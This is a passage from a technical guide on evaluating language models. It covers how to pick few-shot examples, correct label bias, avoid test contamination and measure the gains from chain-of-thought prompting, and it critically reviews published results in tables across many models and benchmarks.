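There should normally be enough examples for every answer category to appear. Beyond that, the right number depends on what the examples are for. Min and colleagues saw little improvement after eight examples on their familiar tasks, but gains can continue much longer. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro improved roughly log-linearly on nine of ten datasets, gaining about the same number of points each time the number of examples doubled. GPT-4o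 also improved on most of them, but less steadily. If the score is still rising at the largest number tried, the evaluator has stopped too early. If the score falls, the raw outputs may show why. For example, the model may have begun to copy earlier answers.

The examples usually come from a dataset's training set, since its questions resemble those in the test. Someone should still check the labels by hand. Writing new examples avoids questions that the model may have memorized, but people tend to write tidier questions than real datasets contain. If scores differ clearly between borrowed and newly written examples, both sets are worth examining more closely.

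The examples should be the same kind of text as the test questions, because random sentences lowered the scores in Min and colleagues' experiments. Some researchers also pick the most similar examples for each test question. This can raise scores, but the result then measures the search program together with the model, and a very similar example may contain the answer. Copying is easy to detect by counting how often a model repeats an answer from its prompt. In a test of factual recall, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 did so in 50.2% of cases, when it should have done so in 24.7%.

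Label balance means giving each category the same number of examples. It keeps the prompt from favouring one answer, but the last few examples can still bias the results, so the order should be random and should change from set to set. Lopsided predictions are a warning sign. If half the reviews in a test are positive and the model labels 85% of all the reviews positive, the prompt is probably at fault. Lu and colleagues found such lopsided predictions in most of their failing prompts.

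An evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each label can check for bias more directly by replacing the review with "N/A", as Zhao and colleagues did. An unbiased model would give 50% to each label, but with one of their prompts GPT-3 gave 61.8% to "Positive". They then divided each label's probability for a review by the same label's probability for "N/A". A review that scored 60% positive would get 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the verdict would change to negative. This correction raised accuracy by up to 30 points, although Lu and colleagues found that the order of the examples still mattered a lot afterwards. An evaluator who applies the correction to the few-shot prompt has to apply it to the baseline as well.

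No example should also appear among the test questions, even in different words. If eight of 200 test questions are in the prompt and the model would otherwise get four of those eight right, copying the answers adds two percentage points to the score. Setting the examples aside before choosing the test questions prevents this, and a search for near-identical wording finds duplicates within the dataset. If a score already exists, the evaluator can remove the overlapping questions and check whether the gain from the examples shrinks.

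A single set of examples may happen to raise or lower the score, so it is better to use several. For a test with four categories, a reasonable plan is to draw five sets of eight examples, two per category, and run the model with one, four and all eight examples from each set. The four should come from the eight, one per category, so that a change in score reflects the number of examples and not a new selection. With one zero-shot run, this makes 16 runs per model, or 8,000 answers on a test of 500 questions. All models should get the same sets. The evaluator can then report the average and spread for each number of examples, and use the spread later when deciding how many questions the test needs.

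Running several values of k also makes comparisons between models fairer, because giving every model five examples may bring one close to its full capability and leave another far below it. In the news-sorting study by Dwivedi and Soni, GPT-4o-mini did best with eight examples and clearly beat the 70B Llama model there, while the Llama model did best with none and won that comparison. A comparison at any single k would have shown a clear winner, but when each model is given its best k, the Llama model leads by only 0.01, which is too little to separate them on 200 articles. It is therefore worth publishing the scores at every k, along with each model's score at the k that suits it best, with that k chosen on separate questions.

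## Adding chain of thought

After choosing the examples, the evaluator can test whether accuracy changes when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The evaluator can keep the same examples for this test or leave them out.

A language model writes one token at a time and does a fixed amount of calculation for each. If the answer comes first, all the work has to fit into the calculations before it. If the model writes intermediate steps first, each step becomes part of the text from which it calculates the next. The model then has several easier problems to solve instead of one hard one, and, as Wei and colleagues pointed out, it can spend more computation on problems with more steps. The probability of an output made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, given a prompt x, is

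p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

so an answer at the end depends on everything before it.

A mistake in one step of a chain of thought carries into the later steps. Suppose a problem takes four steps, the model gets each one right with probability q, and it never corrects a mistake. Its chance of reaching the right answer is q⁴, which is 81% if q is 0.95 but only 6% if q is 0.5. Reasoning raises accuracy only when q⁴ is higher than the model's chance of being right when it answers directly. Reasoning can therefore make a weak model less accurate. It also adds little for a strong model when the question takes only one step.

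### One problem, three prompts

In one GSM8K problem, someone has 10 litres of orange drink that is two-thirds water and spills one litre of it while pouring it into 15 litres of pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. How much water is in the resulting 24 litres? The remaining 9 litres of orange drink contain 6 litres of water and the pineapple drink contains 9, so the answer is 15 litres.

An evaluator can get a chain of thought by putting worked examples, such as the tennis-ball problem described earlier, before this question. The model will usually copy the pattern. It works out that 9 litres of orange drink remain, multiplies by two-thirds to get 6, multiplies 15 by three-fifths to get 9, and ends with "The answer is 15." The examples also set the length, style and layout of the reasoning.

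The evaluator can instead leave out the examples and add Kojima's instruction, "Let's think step by step." The model may do the same sums but write them in its own style, and it may put the answer in a box, in bold or in the middle of a sentence.

The third prompt is the question alone, and the model's response to it depends on its training. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave this problem to two models without any instruction. Mathstral 7B, which was trained for mathematics, wrote a chain of thought in six numbered steps and reached 15. Llama 3.1 8B began with a guess, "16 liters", and then explained it. The explanation reached 15, subtracted the spilled litre a second time, and eventually returned to 16. Pushkin and colleagues chose the problem to show this difference, and Llama does reason well on some other plain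 questions.

### The first results, from 2022

Wei and colleagues compared examples that showed reasoning with the same examples showing only answers, so their baseline was a few-shot score rather than a zero-shot one. They wrote eight examples by hand and used them for four of their five mathematics tests. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that three model families solved. LaMDA and PaLM were Google models.

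| Model | Parameters | Answers only | With reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the standard error of each difference is less than two points. The four gains are well beyond chance, but the loss for the smallest PaLM model is not. Wei and colleagues reported a threshold of around 100 billion parameters, but it was evidently lower for PaLM, whose middle-sized model tripled its score on GSM8K and went from 7.3% to 73.7% on MultiArith.

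Some of the accuracy that small models lose with chain of thought is probably due to how answers are scored. Wei and colleagues noticed that these models often repeated themselves or never reached an answer that a program could read. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 model scored 20.6% without reasoning and 0.9% with it. Random guessing would score about 50%, so nearly all of the model's outputs with reasoning must have lacked a readable answer.

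Three control prompts tested why reasoning helped. The first had the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model write only an equation before answering. The second had it write a row of dots, to give it extra tokens without any content. The third had it write the reasoning after the answer. The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K, on the easier MAWPS word problems, and on joining the last letters of a first name and surname.

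| What the model writes | GSM8K | MAWPS | Last letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 43.2 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3 | 57.9 | 77.5 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 50.1 | not tested |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 41.3 | 7.2 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 43.6 | 0.0 |

Reasoning that came after the answer did not help, as we would expect if the model has to use the written steps to calculate the answer. An equation helped on MAWPS, where many problems translate directly into one, but not on GSM8K. The dots are a weaker control because there were only as many dots as characters in the equation, far fewer than in a chain of thought, and the model's training had not taught it to use them. Extra computation may therefore matter more than this test suggests.

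LaMDA's GSM8K score also depended on the wording of the worked solutions, ranging from 11.1% to 17.6% when they were written by different people or in a terser style. Every version beat the answers-only prompt on that test by several points, but an evaluator who tries only one writer's solutions could underestimate the gain by half.

### Where reasoning helps

By 2024, researchers were using chain of thought on almost every kind of task. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between chain of thought and direct answers from 110 papers presented at three conferences that year. Chain of thought added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.1% without it and 56.8% with it.

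They then ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, without examples in the prompt. For the baseline, they told the model to answer immediately and checked that the answer came early in the output. This makes the comparison cleaner than if the baseline were a plain question. The table gives the models' average accuracy in percent. "Soft reasoning" covers tasks such as working out the culprit in a written murder mystery.

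| Type of task | Direct answer | With reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 | +27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 | +10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | +4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 | +2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | +0.9 |

For the last three categories, Sprague and colleagues tested whether each of the 14 models gained significantly on each of 13 datasets, using a strict threshold because they were making so many comparisons. They found significant gains in 59 of the 182 comparisons. Of these, 26 were on MMLU and its harder successor MMLU Pro, where the gains came mostly from mathematical questions. As much as 95% of the total gain on MMLU came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. The equals sign is an imperfect marker, because a model that reasons has more opportunity to write one, but the result suggests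 that chain of thought helps very little on knowledge questions that don't involve calculation.

The 27.6-point gain for mathematics is probably too low. One of the four datasets in that category is GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions. All 14 models scored between 18% and 28% on it with either prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better than a much weaker Llama 2 model or blind guessing, which looks like a fault in the set-up. If the category average weights its datasets equally, leaving GPQA out raises the gain to about 37 points.

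The symbolic figure may be too high because Llama 2 7B started well below chance on a set of logic problems. With chain of thought, its accuracy rose from 8.3% to 47.7%, but each problem had three possible answers, so guessing would give about 33%. The low starting score suggests that the model's direct answers were in the wrong form or heavily skewed towards one option, so some of the 39-point gain probably has nothing to do with logic.

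Results also vary widely around the average within a category. On one set of soft-reasoning questions, about where people believe objects are, chain of thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 45.3% to 67.6%. On another, about assigning people to tasks, it lowered Qwen 2 72B's accuracy from 66.8% to 58.0%. The categories are a good guide to where reasoning is likely to help, but they don't replace testing on the specific task.

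In another experiment, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from calculation. Models turned each problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program, and then either answered at once, worked through the plan in writing, or passed it to software that ran it. They did much better when they worked through the plan in writing than when they answered at once, and usually better still when software did the calculation. On many datasets, having a plan did not account for most of the gain. A chain-of-thought score on a mathematics test can therefore be well below what the same model could score with a calculator or a Python interpreter.

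The size threshold found in 2022 was specific to the models of that time. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 13.8% to 47.2% on MATH with chain of thought, although it is no larger than the PaLM and LaMDA models that had gained nothing from it on GSM8K. Newer models of that size were trained on many more worked solutions.

### Examples with reasoning in newer models

If a model can already reason on request, worked examples may add little. Cheng and colleagues tested this on all 1,319 GSM8K questions and the 5,000 competition problems in MATH. They asked the model to reason step by step and put its answer in a box even in the zero-shot prompt, so any difference came from the examples alone.

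With a corrected scoring program, the zero-shot prompt beat all the few-shot prompts in this first comparison. The examples had seemed to help because the standard program took the last number in the output as the answer and often misread answers in boxes. Under that program, part of the apparent benefit remained when the questions and solutions in the examples were replaced with "xxx" but the words "So the answer is" were kept. When those words were also removed, the score fell back to the zero-shot level under the same program.

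Cheng and colleagues also tried better examples, with solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and by Qwen2.5-Max. These generally worked better than ordinary examples but only occasionally better than no examples. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" made little difference to Qwen2.5 72B's results. Cheng and colleagues take this as evidence that strong models mostly ignore the examples, and also cite maps of the model's attention, which show how much weight it gives to each earlier part of the text. The maps are weaker evidence than the word-replacement test, because low attention weights don't prove that a passage has no influence.

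Their error counts let us estimate the noise. Llama 3.1 8B got 91 GSM8K questions wrong both with and without eight examples, another 92 only without them, and another 91 only with them. The two scores differ by a single question, yet 183 answers changed from right to wrong or back. When the changes are almost evenly split, the standard error of the difference is the square root of their number divided by the number of questions:

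√(92 + 91) / 1,319 = 0.010, or about one point

A difference on this test therefore needs to be about two points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Cheng and colleagues are right to dismiss the 0.2-point gains from some methods of choosing examples. But by the same reasoning, their result for Llama can't rule out a true gain or loss of up to two points.

Pushkin and colleagues found larger differences when they tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters on GSM8K. The paper came out in August 2026, but the models date from 2024. The few-shot column gives the best score from up to 16 examples from the dataset, averaged over ten random draws.

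| Model | Plain question | "Think step by step" | Best with dataset examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |

Compared with the plain question, adding examples lowered Mathstral's accuracy by 9.6 points and raised Llama's by 13.0. Both differences far exceed the noise, but Qwen's drop of one point does not. The paper's text makes that drop look larger because it gives Qwen's best few-shot score as 83.4%, while the table lists one of 87.6%. Telling the models to think step by step raised Llama's accuracy by 14.1 points, a clear gain, and that of the other two models by 2.3 points each, which is close to the limit of what chance could produce.

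Mathstral probably lost accuracy because of the style of the examples. When Pushkin and colleagues replaced the dataset's solutions with Mathstral's own, its score rose to as much as 83.6%, close to its score with the plain question. A model that reasons well in its own style can evidently do worse when it copies another. Evaluators who want worked examples for such a model could therefore use the model's own correct solutions.

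In the same study, the effect of adding examples depended on how Qwen's answers were scored. With one example, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program looked for the dataset's answer format, and 86.9% when the model received a follow-up request to state only its final answer. The solutions were identical in both cases. With 16 examples, the scores were 81.1% and 84.5%. Increasing the number of examples from one to 16 therefore raised the score by 78 points under the first method but lowered it slightly under the second.

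Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, compared three prompts without examples on successive OpenAI models. The first was the plain question, the second asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the third added strict rules, including a ban on using common sense or outside knowledge. Khan argues that rules help moderately capable models but hurt strong ones, and calls this a "prompting inversion".

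| Model | GSM8K questions | Plain | Step by step | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 86.0 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 97.0 | 99.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 94.0 |

The claim depends on two differences between the rules and the step-by-step prompt: a gain of four points on GPT-4o and a loss of 2.4 on GPT-5. The gain comes from four questions. Even if no question changed in the other direction, all four changes would favour the same prompt by luck one time in eight, as often as four coin tosses all land the same way. The evidence for the loss is stronger, with 79 errors against 48. In the least favourable case, where the two prompts had no errors in common, the standard error would be √127 / 1,317, or 0.86 points, and the difference would still be nearly three times that. So the rules seem to have done worse than the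 simpler prompt on GPT-5, but the study doesn't establish that they did better on GPT-4o.

Khan's examples make the loss plausible. In one, a phone is "two times older" than a one-year-old phone. GPT-5 took this to mean three years old when given the rules, and two years old, as intended, when given the step-by-step prompt.

The step-by-step prompt also beat the plain question on GPT-5 by the same 2.4 points, but that gain is harder to interpret. Only the plain prompt lacked an instruction to state the final answer clearly, and when an output had no marked answer, the scoring program took the last number. Khan gives the example of an answer of 160 minutes followed by "(2 hours and 40 minutes)", which such a program would read as 40. Some of the gain could therefore come from formatting. The result also calls for caution because the paper labels its GPT-5 model as a preview from October 2024,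 although OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and because one case it presents as a failure of step-by-step prompting ends with the right answer.

### When the baseline already contains the reasoning

The differences in these studies don't all measure the same thing, because each study starts from a different prompt.

| Study | Starting prompt | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Examples with answers only | Reasoning in the examples |
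| Sprague and colleagues | Order to answer immediately | Instruction to reason |
| Cheng and colleagues | Instruction to reason | Examples with reasoning |
| Pushkin and colleagues | Plain question | Instruction to reason, or examples with reasoning |
| Khan | Plain question | Instruction to reason, with or without rules |

The plain question causes the most trouble, because reasoning models and many other recent models reason without being asked. Their score on it already includes most of the benefit of reasoning, so the measured gain from adding "think step by step" will be small however much reasoning helps.

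Write D for the model's accuracy when it answers directly, R for its accuracy when it reasons, and s for the share of plain questions on which it reasons anyway. If those questions are no easier or harder than the rest, then

baseline = s × R + (1 − s) × D

gain from asking = R − baseline = (1 − s) × (R − D)

Suppose a model would score 26% without reasoning and 86% with it, and it reasons on 96% of questions without being asked to. Its baseline is then 83.6%, so asking it to reason adds only 2.4 points, even though reasoning raises its score by 60 points. If it already reasoned on every question (s = 1), the gain would be zero. The gain would also be zero if reasoning made no difference, and we can't tell these cases apart from the two scores alone.

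The instruction raised Llama's score by about six times as many points as Mathstral's, but that doesn't mean reasoning is six times as useful to Llama. Mathstral may need reasoning just as much but already do it without the instruction, so that its plain score includes the benefit. Testing this would require measuring both models when they answer directly, without reasoning first.

With an ordinary instruction-tuned model, the evaluator can get direct answers by telling the model to give the answer first, as Sprague and colleagues did, and reading some outputs to check that it complied. It helps to run four prompts on the same questions, asking for direct answers and for reasoning, each with and without examples. The effect of reasoning is then the difference in accuracy between the two prompts with examples, or between the two without.

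With a reasoning model, the evaluator should vary the amount of reasoning rather than the wording of the prompt. Some models let the user turn reasoning off, but the evaluator should still check the outputs, because the model may work through the problem in its visible answer instead. If the model had little training in answering directly, a low score with reasoning off may understate how well it can do so.

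Other models offer levels of reasoning effort, such as low, medium and high. At any level, the model may write very different amounts on easy and hard questions, so the evaluator should record how many tokens it used. A token limit gives tighter control, but it brings back the problem of unfinished answers being marked wrong. To reduce this problem, the evaluator can stop the reasoning at the limit and ask for the best answer so far, using the same follow-up request at every limit.

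The invented results below show how such a run might look for one model on one test. The token limit is the same throughout, and unfinished answers count as wrong.

| Reasoning | Average tokens | Unfinished | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 | 0% | 41% |
| Low effort | 600 | 0% | 70% |
| Medium effort (the default) | 2,000 | 1% | 79% |
| High effort | 7,000 | 6% | 80% |

If adding "think step by step" at the default setting raises accuracy from 79% to 80%, prompting adds one point, while reasoning adds 38. High effort seems to add only one point over medium, but 6% of its responses ran out of tokens before giving an answer. If half of those would have been right, a higher token limit would raise its measured accuracy to 83%.

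Evaluators can compare an older model fairly with a reasoning model by instructing the older model to reason too, and then, where the settings allow, comparing both again on direct answers. The published result should include the reasoning setting, the token limit and the average number of tokens used, because without them readers can't tell how much reasoning the "plain" score already includes.

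## Which models gain from examples

Recent studies mostly find that low-scoring models gain more from examples than high-scoring ones. In the 2020 GPT-3 results, however, the largest model gained the most on average. A model can score badly on one test and still be strong in general, which helps explain the conflict.

### A logic test with 28 models

In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) tested 28 models on default reasoning, drawing reasonable conclusions that further facts could overturn. From "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", it is reasonable to infer that Tweety flies, until someone adds that Tweety is a penguin. The models had to answer with only yes or no. There were 20 questions for each type of inference, plus matching questions about made-up things such as "zarpies", and the reported percentages are consistent with a total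 of about 600. The few-shot prompt began with four solved questions. The table shows accuracy in percent for 12 of the models.

| Model | No examples | With examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 96.5 | 89.7 | −6.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.7 | 95.0 | +2.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 91.4 | 92.7 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 89.0 | 88.4 | −0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.9 | 76.6 | −10.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 86.4 | 94.5 | +8.1 |
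| Llama 2 13B | 79.9 | 82.7 | +2.8 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 78.2 | 94.5 | +16.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 78.1 | 77.1 | −1.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.2 | 79.9 | +28.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 50.8 | 75.9 | +25.1 |
| Code Llama 34B | 6.5 | 20.3 | +13.8 |

Of the 28 models, the ten that started below 60% accuracy gained 14.6 points on average, and the other 18 gained 1.6. This looks like strong evidence that weak models benefit more.

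However, a model could score about 80% on this test by always answering yes, because yes is the right answer for 12 of the 15 types of inference in the main score. The few-shot prompt printed in the paper seems to contain only examples with the answer yes. Llama 2 7B ended at 79.9%, almost the same as always answering yes, and none of the ten low scorers ended higher. Code Llama 34B gained 13.8 points but still reached only about 20%, the score for always answering no.

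So the examples may have made these models more likely to say yes without improving their reasoning. Kirkpatrick and Sterken suspect that some models say yes regardless of the logic, because those models also said yes when asked whether the same conclusions followed deductively, even though they don't. Comparing the number of yes answers with and without examples would show how much of each gain came from saying yes more often.

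The May 2024 version of GPT-4o made a more convincing gain, because it reached 94.5%, which a model can't do by always saying yes. The examples helped it with questions where one individual is an exception and the conclusion concerns another, on which it had done no better than chance. For instance, if dogs have tails, Chuck and David are dogs, and Chuck has no tail, can we infer that David has one? Kirkpatrick and Sterken count GPT-4o among the weaker models because of its baseline, but in general it was much stronger than Llama 2 13B, which had a slightly higher baseline on this test.

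### Sorting texts with four examples

In *TextReasoningBench*, Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared prompts with no examples to prompts with four examples on five sets of texts. They tested only two models this way, GPT-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Their discussion gives some changes in percentage points and others as percentages of the baseline, so a rise they report as 37.79% is 16.6 points of F1. The table gives baselines and gains in accuracy, in percentage points. The last two columns show the gains from examples when both prompts also asked for step-by-step reasoning.

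| Test | Texts | GPT-5.2 baseline | GPT-5.2 gain | Qwen3-8B baseline | Qwen3-8B gain | GPT-5.2 gain, with reasoning | Qwen3-8B gain, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | about 500 | 87.8 | +0.8 | 78.5 | +7.5 | +1.7 | +0.9 |
| Question types | 500 | 93.0 | +0.6 | 80.2 | −3.0 | +1.0 | +8.1 |
| Film reviews | 872 | 94.5 | +1.5 | 92.1 | +1.7 | +1.0 | +2.1 |
| Irony | 784 | 85.4 | +1.4 | 49.1 | +12.6 | +3.6 | +11.7 |
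| Sarcasm | 1,400 | 82.8 | +1.1 | 32.1 | +11.9 | +3.1 | +13.6 |

(The paper lists 7,600 news articles, but it labels the results as a subset and its accuracies fit one of 500.)

On average, examples added 6.7 points for Qwen3-8B and 1.6 for GPT-5.2. All four of Qwen's gains above ten points came from the irony and sarcasm tests. Each of these has two labels, so guessing would score 50%. Qwen scored 32.1% on sarcasm without examples and only 43.9% with them. A starting score that far below chance suggests that it strongly favoured the wrong label, and that the examples partly corrected this. The gain is therefore weak evidence about whether Qwen can recognise sarcasm. With reasoning, its irony score rose from 66.5% to 78.2%, which is better evidence that examples helped it judge the texts because both scores are above chance.

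Size alone doesn't explain the low baseline on sarcasm, since Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.5% with the same plain prompt. If Guo and colleagues had used that model for the few-shot comparison, the gap between small and large models might have been much narrower.

Qwen classified about 15 fewer of the 500 questions correctly when given examples, a drop that could be due to chance. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model relied too much on the examples. The four examples also couldn't cover all six question types, which may have skewed the answers.

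GPT-5.2's gains were small but positive in all ten comparisons, so examples probably helped it a little. Its high baselines left it less room to improve, and the next section discusses how this affects the comparison between the two models.

### Better prompts and leaderboard rankings

Leaderboards usually give every model the same prompt. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tested how much this affects HELM, a public leaderboard that started at Stanford University. They ran six models on seven tests of mathematics, science and medicine, with 308 to 1,000 questions each. The baseline was HELM's usual prompt, which included no examples or instructions to reason. The table shows the average accuracy across the seven tests, in percent. "Best gain" is based on whichever of their prompts gave that model its highest average.

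| Model | HELM prompt | Reasoning, no examples | Reasoning and examples | Best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 59.0 | 60.3 | +12.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 | +7.0 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 65.7 | 65.9 | +4.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 66.2 | 66.2 | +4.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 69.4 | 69.3 | +5.0 |
| o3-mini | 70.9 | 72.7 | 73.1 | +2.3 |

The best gains shrink almost steadily as the baseline rises, but the examples added very little to them. For the "reasoning and examples" column, a program collected training questions that the model had answered correctly, tried 16 random sets of up to three as examples, and kept the set that scored best on separate questions. Compared with asking for reasoning alone, this added 1.3 points for Qwen and less than half a point for every other model. The study is therefore good evidence that weaker models gain more from being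 told to reason. o3-mini, the only reasoning model in the group, gained the least.

The effect of a new prompt layout can easily be mistaken for the effect of examples. On MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, Qwen3 4B scored 4.7% with the HELM prompt and 11.5% when Aali and colleagues put the same instruction in a different layout, still without examples or a request for reasoning. They also tested two prompts with examples but no reasoning, and their reported averages imply that the model scored about 10.7% with each. Compared only with the HELM baseline, the examples would seem to add about six points, although the new layout alone did at least as well.

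The better prompts changed the order of the six models on five of the seven tests. On GSM8K, GPT-4o went from 2.9 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash to 6.5 points ahead, and Qwen3 4B rose from last place to second. The leader changed on two tests, both times from o3-mini to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On MedCalc-Bench, Claude went from 13 points behind o3-mini to 0.6 points ahead. That lead is only six questions out of 1,000, so it is safer to say Claude caught up.

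Some of the new rankings may be no fairer than the old ones. Aali and colleagues limited outputs to fewer than 200 tokens, which leaves little room for written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came last of the six models on GSM8K and never scored above 84.0%, possibly because some of its answers were cut off. Counting the unfinished answers would show whether that is the reason.

Comparisons between models are also unfair when only one model's prompt has been optimised. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, Qwen3 4B scored 78.8% with an optimised prompt, close to GPT-4o's 81.7% on the public leaderboard. GPT-4o's score was obtained without a search for a better prompt.

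### Learning to use an unfamiliar map

The tests so far use tasks that models probably saw in some form during training. On an entirely new task, stronger models might gain more from examples instead. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) tested models on such a task in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*.

In one experiment, researchers placed fruits on the squares of a hidden grid and wrote a list of 48 to 80 fruits in the order that someone would meet them when wandering from one square to the next. The model had to work out from this list alone which fruits were neighbours. It then saw a few pairs, such as lime and fig, that illustrated a move of two squares to the right, and had to make the same move from another fruit. Both open and commercial models had failed at this task in earlier research.

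Each solved example in this study is another whole grid, with its own list, pairs and answer. The fruits are in different places each time, so the model can't copy an answer from one grid to the next. Matsutani and colleagues tested Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on five grid shapes, with 300 questions per shape and up to 32 examples. All three models did better with examples on every shape, and the improvement levelled off as the number of examples grew. Across the study, examples helped nine models from seven families.

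Even the model with four billion parameters improved when given examples of an unfamiliar task, which suggests that strong models aren't the only ones that can learn this way. Stronger models may still gain more.

Matsutani and colleagues also examined what changed inside the models. They trained a simple program to take the numbers a model computes while reading the list and work out which fruits were neighbours. It did this about equally well whether or not the prompt contained examples, so the models already had a rough map of the grid. The researchers then erased the map from the model's internal state and compared the damage with that from erasing something random. The difference was greater when the prompt contained examples, so the examples led the model to make more use of the map it already had.

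That explanation accounts for only part of the gain. Matsutani and colleagues point out that examples can also teach shortcuts, such as ruling out some possible answers. Examples from grids of a different shape also helped, so the benefit doesn't depend on seeing the same layout solved.

They found similar improvements on the board game Othello, on web tasks and on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the model must infer how one coloured grid turns into another. The ARC-AGI result needs some caution. Completely correct solutions were rare, so they counted correct squares instead, and copying the input grid gets 51.4% of the squares right on the first version of the test.

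### Need, use and harm

One explanation fits most of these results. A model gains when the examples supply something that it lacks and is able to use. We can write this as

gain = n × u − h

The need, n, is the share of questions that the model gets wrong without examples because it lacks something the examples contain. Of those questions, u is the share that it gets right with examples. The harm, h, is the share of questions that it gets right without examples but wrong with them. The formula leaves out answers that change by chance. The invented numbers below show how the formula can produce very different gains.

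| Case | Need (n) | Use (u) | Harm (h) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, unclear answer format | 40% | 75% | 2% | +28 |
| Strong model, same test | 2% | 100% | 1% | +1 |
| Weak model, unfamiliar rule | 70% | 10% | 2% | +5 |
| Strong model, unfamiliar rule | 70% | 80% | 1% | +55 |
| Strong model, misleading examples | 0% | – | 7% | −7 |

Large gains for weak models fit the first two rows if those models mainly needed to learn the answer format or to stop favouring one label, both of which are easy to pick up from examples. This could explain the results for Llama 2 7B on the logic test and Qwen3-8B on sarcasm, and probably the small Llama model's large gain in Dwivedi and Soni's news-sorting study. GPT-5.2 needed little help with either and gained little.

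The 2020 LAMBADA results are closer to the two rows about an unfamiliar rule. GPT-3 models of every size needed the examples to identify the expected kind of answer, but the examples raised the largest model's accuracy and lowered the smallest's. In the grid experiment, every model also needed the examples, and even the smallest could make some use of them. So whether a model can use examples depends on both its size and the task.

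An average gain near zero doesn't show whether examples had no effect or helped on some questions and hurt on others. When Cheng and colleagues added examples, Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score barely changed, although many answers went from wrong to right and many others from right to wrong. Chance probably accounts for some of those changes.

### What the explanation leaves open

The formula doesn't predict when examples will do harm. On the logic test, Claude 3 Opus answered about 41 fewer questions correctly with examples than without, a loss of 6.8 points. Chance is very unlikely to explain this loss, because its standard error would be about 1.5 points even if none of the model's errors were the same under both prompts. An increased tendency to say yes can't explain the whole loss either, because Opus lost accuracy on questions like the one about Chuck and David, where yes is the right answer.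 Kirkpatrick and Sterken suggest that the examples added noise, but this mostly restates the result. The paper prints only one set of four examples, and another set might not have caused the same loss.

Models with similar baselines can also get opposite results from examples. On the logic test, Yi 34B started at 85.9% and gained 6.3 points, whereas Llama 3.1 8B started at 86.9% and lost 10.3. Nobody measured beforehand how much either model needed the examples, so we can't test whether only Yi needed them. If we infer the need from the gain, that explanation will fit any result and can't predict which models will gain.

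The choice of models also makes it hard to isolate a cause. Most of the studies compare a few models on one kind of task, and the weaker models are often older, smaller and trained differently. Comparing models within one family removes some of these differences. Among the Claude 3 models on the logic test, the weakest gained 25.1 points and the strongest lost 6.8. In the Gemma 2 family, though, starting score predicted the gain better than size did. The larger model gained 8.1 points and the smaller one 2.3, because the larger one had started lower.

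Even comparisons within a model family can mislead. To run the open models on their own computers, Kirkpatrick and Sterken compressed them, which can lower accuracy. They stored most of the models at six bits per parameter but used three bits for three large ones, including Llama 2 70B. This heavier compression may partly explain why Llama 2 70B scored below Llama 2 13B.

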